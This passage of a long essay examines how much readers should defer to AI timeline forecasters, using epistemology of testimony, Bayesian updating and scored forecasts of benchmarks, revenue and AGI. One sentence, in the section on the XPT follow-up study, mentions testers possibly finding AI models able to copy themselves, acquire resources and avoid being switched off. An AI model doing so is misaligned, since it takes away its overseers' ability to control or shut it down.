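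Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

Lackey's best reply is that a reader can reject the expert's answer only where she is surest of her own. Suppose she does this in 11 of their 44 disagreements and is right in 9 of those 11. She then gets 87 questions right, more than the expert does. Following an expert except when she is certain the expert is wrong is therefore better than always following, provided that her certainty is reliable. But this requires her to keep weighing her own reasons, which pre-emption does not allow.

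Readers can safely disagree with some claims in AI forecasts. Douthat probably can when Kokotajlo predicts how fast a government can approve factories. But he would probably do better to defer to Kokotajlo on how much a shortage of chips would slow down a brilliant AI researcher.

Zagzebski makes an exception for absurd advice. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient can conclude that the doctor is no authority. Lackey answers that the patient can find the prescription absurd only by weighing it against everything else he knows about pills, and pre-emption requires him to set those reasons aside.

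Two more of her objections matter especially for timelines. When two authorities disagree, a reader who has set aside his own reasons has no basis for choosing between them. And someone who loses faith in an authority he has followed for years is left with very little, because he had no need to collect other evidence. A journalist who took every date from the same forecaster would be in this position if that forecaster turned out to be unreliable.

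Forecasts also express degrees of confidence. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that pre-emption gives especially bad results when the follower and the authority already lean the same way. Suppose an engineer thinks, from what she has seen at work, that AI is 70% likely to take over her job by 2030. She then hears the same figure from a forecaster who has never visited her firm. Two separate lines of evidence should normally make her more confident than either one alone. If she replaces her reasons with the forecaster's, she stays at 70% and ignores what she has seen.

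Lackey thinks people should treat the expert as an adviser, whose opinion is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Her model is the expert witness at a trial. Nobody tells the jurors to adopt the witness's conclusion, and often each side brings its own witness.

An adviser should also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, and her only basis is what a competent colleague told her in a hurried conversation. The diagnosis is correct, and she may even know it is, but she cannot tell him anything about the test results behind it. Von der Leyen was in much the same position with her claim about human reasoning. The Commission's evidence for it turned out to be statements by three company heads.

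Lackey thinks her account makes it easier to choose among experts who disagree, because even people who cannot tell which expert is more reliable can tell which one explains things clearly, listens and keeps an open mind. This may be true of the hospital ethics consultant she has in mind, but it is much less convincing for forecasts. *AI 2027* was engaging partly because Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts, but his rewriting did not make the dates more accurate.

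On the main question, though, Lackey's account suits timelines better, because most readers know something relevant and hear from more than one forecaster. A minister who gives up pre-emption still isn't free to ignore experts. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) examines what duties people might still have towards those who know more than they do. It seems safe to include finding out what such people think and weighing it honestly.

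### How far one forecast should move a reader

If a forecast is evidence, a reader can use Bayes' rule to work out how much it should change his view. He needs to estimate how likely he thought the claim was before he heard the forecaster, and how many times more likely the forecaster would be to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. He then hears a forecaster say that it will, and he judges that she is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false. His odds start at 1:9. He multiplies them by three and gets 3:9, which is 3 chances in 12, or 25%.

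Of a thousand claims of this kind, suppose 100 are true and 900 are false. If the forecaster would make 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, she makes 60 true claims and 180 false ones. When a reader hears her make one of these 240 claims, it has a 25% chance of being true.

Even if the forecaster is 80% sure of her claim, the reader should still give it a 25% chance. For him to reach 80%, she would have to be 36 times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. He can think she is probably wrong even if he considers her the best-informed person he has heard on the subject.

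Mai mentioned a different rule, for a reader who knows the forecaster's probability and has no other evidence. The reader multiplies his own odds by the forecaster's. A forecaster at 75% has odds of 3:1, so the reader in this example, who starts at 10%, would again end up at 25%. The rule makes sense if the forecaster started from even odds. But if she also started at 10%, her evidence multiplied her odds by 27, and a reader who fully trusted her handling of it should go to 75% as well. It therefore helps to ask forecasters where they started, which they seldom mention.

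The reader's own starting point matters just as much. After hearing the forecaster with the ratio of three, a reader who began at 50% should move to 75%, while one who began at 1% and trusts her equally should move to just under 3%. The starting figure must also exclude the effect of anything the reader has already heard from her, perhaps through a newspaper, or he will count her opinion twice.

A reader at 10% who moves a quarter of the way towards 80%, as people typically did in Harvey and Fischer's advice experiments, ends up at 27.5%. That is nearly right in this example, but only by luck. If the forecaster's likelihood ratio were 30, the right answer would be about 77%. If she would make the same claim whatever the evidence, her ratio would be 1, and the reader should stay at 10%.

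A ratio below one would mean that hearing the claim should make the reader less confident in it. Geoffrey Miller, also replying to Clarke, warned of what he called "anti-deference". His example was people who hear Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of deep learning, argue that current methods cannot produce AGI, and respond by expecting AGI sooner. That would be rational only if Marcus were more likely to say this when it is false than when it is true, and very few people have that kind of track record.

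The reader can't look up a forecaster's ratio, so he has to estimate it from what he knows about her. With several forecasters, he can multiply their ratios only if each forecast adds evidence independent of the others.

### The argument for deferring

Why should a reader give any forecaster a ratio above one? The usual argument has four premises:

1. The author knows more about AI than the reader does.
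2. Knowing more about AI makes the author's forecast more accurate.
3. The reader can identify authors who know more.
4. The reader cannot do better alone.

If all four are true, the reader should move towards the author's forecast, although they do not settle how far.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, made the classic case for relying on experts. He listed things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car's carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something by having good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. Otherwise people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person would hold a smaller share of the evidence. Someone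 who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs.

Specialists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. They spent about 50 person-years making and improving the equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting the data, and then one group spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. Hardwig noted that many coauthors of such a paper do not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. AI forecasters are in a similar position. For instance, Lifland and colleagues' November dates depend heavily on METR's reading of documents that outsiders cannot see.

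A chain of deference is sound only if somebody at the end of it has the evidence. Evan Gaensbauer, another of Clarke's commenters, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach some threshold, which they believed because clever people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from other clever people and from Demis Hassabis. Almost nobody could explain the reasoning. The prediction came true about a year later, but Gaensbauer could no longer remember what the threshold was, so the case is a weak test of deferring.

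Readers can usually grant that an AI timeline forecaster knows more about AI than they do. They can be much less sure that this makes the forecast more accurate. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are hardly better than novices'.

The premise that readers cannot do better alone is true of most of a forecast, but not all of it. Hardwig allowed that a layman can raise objections, but thought only the expert could judge whether they were any good. That seems right for an objection about chips, but a scenario as broad as *AI 2027* covers some fields in which its authors are laymen.

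Hardwig also thought that a layman who picks a lesser expert by mistake will still do better than he would alone. This is plausible in medicine, where even a mediocre cardiologist knows a lot about hearts, but it is riskier with timelines. If one expert predicts 2027 and another predicts 2050, a government that fully adopts the wrong date may do worse than if it had stayed undecided.

Hardwig conceded that deference breaks down when people cannot find out who the experts are. He thought that when the best experts disagree, a rational layman must suspend judgement or admit that his belief has no rational basis. He also accepted that a layman may refuse to defer because he suspects that the expert has a stake in the matter, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among specialists, who can test one another's arguments, but a non-specialist cannot fully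 check an argument and so has to judge the person making it.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked which of two apparent experts a novice should believe when their claims conflict, a problem Hardwig had mostly left aside. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, the novice can try to judge the issue or the people, and Goldman and his successors chose the people because the experts' training gives them too great an advantage over the novice on the issue. A reader who has to choose between Lifland and Tadepalli on superintelligence is in the novice's position.

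Goldman listed five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including any formal credentials
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

The arguments are the hardest for a novice to use. Many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can know whether they are true. A novice also struggles to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. But he can watch how the debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other repeatedly has none, the first probably knows more. The novice can conclude this without knowing whether any of the answers is correct.

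Steve Newman, for example, objected to *AI 2027* over the slowest step in research. A non-specialist who cannot judge the reply that the authors endorsed can at least see that it addresses the objection. But this reader found the exchange in a round-up that the authors wrote, which was always likely to favor them.

An unanswered objection can also mislead. Nobody has fully answered Tadepalli's objection about computing power at Anthropic, but the relevant figures are not public, so the lack of a full answer isn't evidence that the other side knows less. Goldman himself warned that quick, smooth answers may come from practice at debating rather than knowledge.

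Goldman's other sources of evidence don't require a novice to follow the technical argument, but each has a weakness. The agreement of a guru's followers adds no support to his opinion if they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. Credentials depend on the judgement of the people who award them. Interests are often easy to discover and can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But both experts may have something to gain. Goldman thought track records might be the best source, although a novice can only occasionally discover them.

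Emrik added that people seldom devote a career to a subject unless they already believe in it, which is a problem for relying on either agreement or credentials. In the survey he quoted, 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards the existence of God, compared with 16% of all philosophers who responded. Asking full-time AI forecasters whether AGI is coming soon may be the same mistake as asking only philosophers of religion about God. However, the forecasters may also have chosen the work because the evidence for early AGI is good.

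In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) was more hopeful than Goldman, who called his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". She argued that citizens who cannot assess complex science can still reliably assess whether trustworthy scientists agree about it. She developed criteria for doing this, applied them to human-caused global warming, and found the task easy for anyone with an ordinary education and web access. But surveys showed a gap between American public opinion and the scientific consensus, so an easy method was evidently not enough to persuade the public.

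Cormick and Edelsztein, in *Scratching where it doesn't itch*, count Anderson's strategy among the most influential for public controversies about settled science. The date of AGI is not settled, so the strategy cannot supply one, but it can answer cruder questions, such as whether AGI in the 2030s is a fringe idea. A reader can learn in an afternoon from Negele and colleagues' review that it is not, though many politicians seem not to have found this out.

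### Whether only forecasters can recognise good forecasters

In some fields, a person may need to be an expert to recognise one. Nguyen calls these fields cognitive islands in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Outsiders cannot test expertise in such a field themselves, and the field is not connected to another where they can. Ethics and art are plausible examples. Car repair is not a cognitive island, because a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a repaired car starts.

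Nguyen thinks outsiders on an island can fall into a trap, though he does not think they are helpless. A person with poor judgement picks bad experts and learns from them, which makes his judgement worse and his next choice of expert worse still. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. The same thing could happen with AI timelines. A reader who starts out sure that AGI is a fantasy will find the sceptics the most sensible people on the subject and learn from them whom else to take seriously, and a reader who starts out sure that AGI is two years away can do the same with people who expect it soon.

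Non-specialists can check some AI forecasts once the predicted date arrives. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only someone with special knowledge could say whether it would happen, but on the day anybody in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. Onlookers who have learned no astronomy can still work out that a forecaster who keeps getting such things right must know something.

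Some AI predictions are nearly as easy to check. Anyone can find out whether an AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by a given year. Other milestones, such as an Automated Coder, are harder to check because their definitions depend on things no outsider can observe, in this case what a company would rather give up.

The dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave in August 2026 show how long a reader might have to wait for evidence about whose forecasts to trust. If everyone agreed that an Automated Coder had arrived by November 2027, that would favour Kokotajlo. He gave it an even chance, while Lifland's median was more than two years later. If there were still none in April 2030, and nobody had deliberately slowed development, that would favour Lifland. He gave that outcome nearly 50% and Kokotajlo only 10%, so a reader who had trusted them equally should then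 favour Lifland by about five to one. But that evidence would come too late for an official who has to decide in 2027.

It would also be evidence about coding, and the reader may care more about what comes afterwards. Whether AI forecasting is an island for those later questions depends on how closely they are linked to the ones that can be checked now. Astronomers use the same equations to predict next year's eclipse and one in 2130, but nobody has equations like that for AI. A forecaster can do well on next year's coding tests by extending a trend, but to predict when TED-AI will arrive she also has to judge how much AI will speed up its own development and when a shortage of chips will slow it down. Success on the tests is some evidence that she understands these things, but it is much weaker than the evidence that one correct eclipse prediction gives about an astronomer's next one. A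 reader who has watched her do well should therefore give her a higher ratio for a claim about 2027 than for one about 2040.

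## Whether expertise in AI brings skill in forecasting it

People who argue for deferring to AI experts assume that those who know more about AI forecast it more accurately. But a newspaper may call someone an AI expert for any of at least three abilities: working out why a model failed to train properly and fixing it, predicting how well the best model will do on some test next year, or predicting how such a model will affect jobs or elections. A person can easily have one of these abilities without the others.

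In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that the experts they surveyed disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they had different views on the pace of AI progress. Two of these experts could accept the same date for AGI and still expect very different rates of economic growth, and a reader could not tell which of them was right from knowing how models work.

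### When experience produces good judgement

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made excellent decisions in seconds, while Kahneman was known for showing how often confident people are wrong. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that experience leads to sound judgement under two conditions: the same signs must usually come before the same results, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

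Nurses who care for premature babies meet both conditions. Infections tend to begin with similar small signs, and a blood test soon shows whether a nurse was right to worry. Professional stock pickers also get feedback, but the market is too irregular for them to learn much from it. They may feel as confident as the nurses, so Kahneman and Klein warned against treating confidence as a sign of skill. They added that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another without noticing the difference.

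Many AI researchers are probably skilled at their work without being skilled at forecasting AI progress. A researcher who adjusts a model's training may find out within days whether the model improved, and after a few years she should have good instincts about what to try next. She gets no such practice at predicting how fast the whole field will move, which also depends on investment, the supply of chips and other people's discoveries.

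Some timeline questions come closer than others to meeting the two conditions. Benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do, produce clear scores, and companies release new models every few weeks. The scores often follow a trend, so someone who forecast them every month could learn from her mistakes. The same is true of AI companies' revenue. The question of when AGI will arrive meets neither condition. AGI will arrive at most once, nobody has practice at predicting it, and the feedback will come too late to improve the forecast.

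Questions about AI's effects on society fall in between. Economists can study the effects of earlier technologies, but these appear slowly and are hard to separate from other causes. The number of American bank tellers, for instance, did not peak until decades after the first cash machines.

### Political experts and superforecasters

Much of the research on forecasting skill is about politics. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next, and he wondered what it meant to call them experts (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that most did little better than chance, and no better than well-read amateurs. Those who drew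 on many theories and sources did better than those who explained everything with a single theory.

Tetlock later helped run a team in a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies, and he and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of participants superforecasters. A claim then spread that the best amateurs had beaten professional intelligence analysts by 30%. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced this claim to an unpublished study that had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. In a fair comparison, the amateurs' lead shrank to 10%, which was not statistically significant.

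Leech and Yagudin think the best forecasters are slightly better than experts in the fields researchers have studied. But they give a case in which experts clearly did better. American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not put it above 50% until mid-February.

The study most relevant to AI compared experts with experienced forecasters on 217 questions about infectious diseases. The experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, but experts who also had forecasting experience did best. This suggests that subject knowledge and forecasting practice both help. However, the experts all chose to take part in a forecasting project, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their colleagues.

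### Older forecasts of AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the oldest from 1950. More than a third of the predictions gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If people in 1970 and people in 2000 both say "in about twenty years", at least one group is wrong, and neither seems to have learned much from the state of the technology.

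This habit may persist. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares surveys in which AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047, the latter in 2023. The researchers may have moved the date because AI had improved, or they may have followed the same habit, since 2047 was 24 years away at the time. The review leaves open which explanation is right.

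Researchers have also answered many narrower questions, which are easier to score. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school essay. In 2023 Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found that six were too early and six were too late. Their median date for the high school essay was 2023, which was right.

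When Grace asked the same questions in 2022, 740 researchers answered, most of them new to the survey, and they did terribly. By Alexander's count, AI reached nine of the milestones before the researchers' median date and none after it. The researchers had thought eight of the nine less than 10% likely to come so soon. They even gave future dates for a few things AI had already done. For example, they expected that in 2027 AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which it had been able to do since 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five more of the milestones, for which the researchers' medians had been between four and ten years away.

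Alexander suspects that many researchers weren't really drawing on their knowledge of AI, and instead picked a number of years that sounded right for a fairly hard problem, giving much the same number in 2022 as in 2016. The typical milestone's predicted date moved three years later over those six years, about half as far as it would have if researchers had given exactly the same number both times. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky.

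People with forecasting experience found AI questions hard too. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula on both sets, but by less on the AI questions. The smaller margin might mean that AI is hard to predict, or only that the site asked harder questions about it.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the two kinds of expertise directly. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions (out of 172) that had answers by 2025. Four of them were about AI:

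| Result | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. This makes some sense, because anyone who follows the news has a usable idea of how governments behave, but in 2022 few people outside the field had a usable idea of how language models improve.

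On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and this time the experts were further off. Superforecasters had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected fast progress in whichever technology they studied, which was a good guess for AI but not for hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters did better than an algorithm that extended the current trend.

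### Forecasts scored since 2025

Tests since 2025 have been better, with more people and more questions about AI itself. For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted where several measures of AI would stand at the end of that year. Of these, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of all the forecasters thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group, scored the forecasts after the year ended, in collaboration with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

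| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
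| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, and they were not consistently too high or too low. But they were somewhat easier to make than the table suggests. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and partway through, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. People who answered after the announcement had a much smaller increase left to predict.

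Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at cybersecurity contests might also be good at cyberattacks. Knowledge of AI systems does not help much in predicting how companies will behave.

The same people who predicted AI progress on benchmarks well were much less reliable on revenue and public concern. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected more than three times as much public concern as there was. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, while actual growth was about 4.8 times.

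The largest ongoing test is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, who earned that name mostly by predicting geopolitical events.

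LEAP's experts are also a broad group. Of the 277 who answered one survey in August and September 2025, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in the AI industry, and the other 157 were economists or staff at policy think tanks. When the group forecasts badly, the results therefore don't reflect only the people who build AI.

AI experts have also done badly at forecasting benchmarks. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which is the longest software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The record at 80% success was then 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a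 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model, which passed the public's year-end forecast in less than three weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

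That last figure comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Benjamin Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. A reader who assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

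Company leaders' forecasts have a fairly good record over this period, with some exceptions. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a statement in which Elon Musk expected an AI smarter than any human at anything that year, or "next year for sure". Company leaders also have reasons to promise a lot, so their record might not stay as good if progress slowed.

Todd is also a panellist and publishes his own forecasting errors. In 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says he was unsure whether to follow an older, slower trend or the faster one that began in 2024, and often put his forecast halfway between them. He also underestimated how quickly scores can rise from a low base. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long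 as one from 10% to 20%.

Most of the AI Digest respondents had little seniority, and they answered at least seven months before Todd did. Yet they expected AI to reach 40% on FrontierMath a full year before the date he gave for 32%. The two surveys may have counted scores slightly differently, but the gap is large. It suggests that following AI closely may help more than seniority, at least for predicting next year's scores.

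The panel also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 was too low, with the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario was too fast on most other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to 75%.

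Todd's comparison probably overstates slightly how much the forecasters underestimated AI progress. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but nobody could be sure it was too high until the year was over. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue might turn out to be an overestimate. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

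#### Mathematics

The biggest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences said when they expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the seven in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. It was the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Grace's earlier surveys asked when AI would prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. The median answer was 2066 in 2016 and 2037 in 2022, and both dates were far too late.

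LEAP's experts were less wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median estimate of the chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium problem as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so technical knowledge seems to have made little difference. Todd, who expected more progress on benchmarks than most, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

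The panellists' written reasons are more informative than their probabilities. Those who gave high chances often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem later turned out to be Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low chances tended to ignore his claim or dismiss it as corporate talk. One of them quoted the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

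The company leader was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although a different company published the solution. The Clay institute's president was better placed than almost anyone to judge how hard the problems were. But the answer also depended on how fast AI was improving, and knowledge of mathematics was not enough to judge that.

Some of the low forecasts partly reflected the prize rules, not just doubts about AI. The institute cannot award the money until at least two years after a solution appears, and many panellists thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 nearly impossible.

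### A trial in which the experts expected too much

Experts sometimes overestimate AI. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Before it knew the results, METR asked specialists to predict how much time the tools would save. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time tasks took by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%.

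In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. Machine learning experts had predicted that AI would speed the work up, even though they knew far more about the tools than most people do. They may have relied on benchmark scores, which come from tidy, self-contained problems. The programmers in the trial were fixing software they had worked on for years, so an AI new to that software could add little to what they already knew.

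The programmers themselves were still wrong after finishing the work, when they estimated that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. They had used the tools for weeks but never saw how long the same task would have taken without them, so they lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary. A programmer's report that AI has doubled her output may be wrong for the same reason.

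The result did not stay true for long. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many programmers kept certain tasks out of the trial because they no longer wanted to do them without AI, so METR thought the real saving was probably larger. Its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic also suggested a large benefit. The experts who expected a large benefit in early 2025 seem to have expected it too soon, while the researchers who predicted a mathematical breakthrough in 2054 chose too distant a date.

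### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

In Todd's ranking, company leaders were nearly right about benchmarks, while superforecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. This gives some reason to think the leaders may be nearly right about AGI too, but the evidence is weaker than the number of scored questions suggests.

One problem is that the questions are not independent. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results came about largely because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally should now favour the experts by probably nearer to three to one than to 65 to one, which is roughly what multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were unrelated. Todd's 18 months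 have the same weakness, because anyone who habitually expects fast progress will look skilful on every question when progress is fast.

Which group expects faster progress also depends on the question. In spring 2026, LEAP asked whether most of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, defining it as AI that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both gave this an 80% chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. In 2022, superforecasters had underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but they may have since corrected for this. If so, a reader who moved the superforecasters' AGI date earlier for the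 same reason would be correcting for it twice.

The expert date of 2050 is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. The experts put half of that chance before 2050 and three-quarters before 2065. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, they gave it about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median would be in the late 2050s. They gave these answers four months before OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution.

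People can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland disagree mainly about how much progress towards AGI a high score represents, rather than how fast scores will rise, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts from either man would not settle their disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

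The 2022 tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to find out whose long-term views deserved more trust. They compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. Because the estimates were of risks rather than dates, and many of the scored questions were unrelated to AI, people who forecast AI benchmarks well may still have special knowledge about AGI, though nobody has shown that they do.

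Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up study in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The study brought together 22 people with opposite views on whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best question they found would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

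The average is so small partly because the sceptics thought the most telling events were unlikely. They gave about a 1% chance that independent testers would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

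The 2022 tournament will eventually provide a more direct test. One of its questions is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

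## Credentials and past predictions as evidence about an author

People who recommended *AI 2027* usually began with its authors. Scott Alexander opened his introduction on Astral Codex Ten with an August 2021 essay by Kokotajlo that described the next five years of AI. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed some exceptions. In a video, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours praised a "thoroughly impressive group of researchers" and went straight on to Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions.

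Some critics of the *AI 2027* forecast still spoke well of the forecasters. A review in Inference Magazine called the team "well-credentialled to forecast capabilities progress". But it argued that a superhuman coder could arrive at any time from 2027 to 2035, and would make AI research between 20% and three times faster, whereas the scenario assumes five times. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus wrote that the authors "have chops" and deserved a hearing, but complained that the scenario used narrative technique in place of forecasting. Both critics took the credentials as a reason to read the forecast carefully, but did not accept it on that basis.

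### What the credentials show

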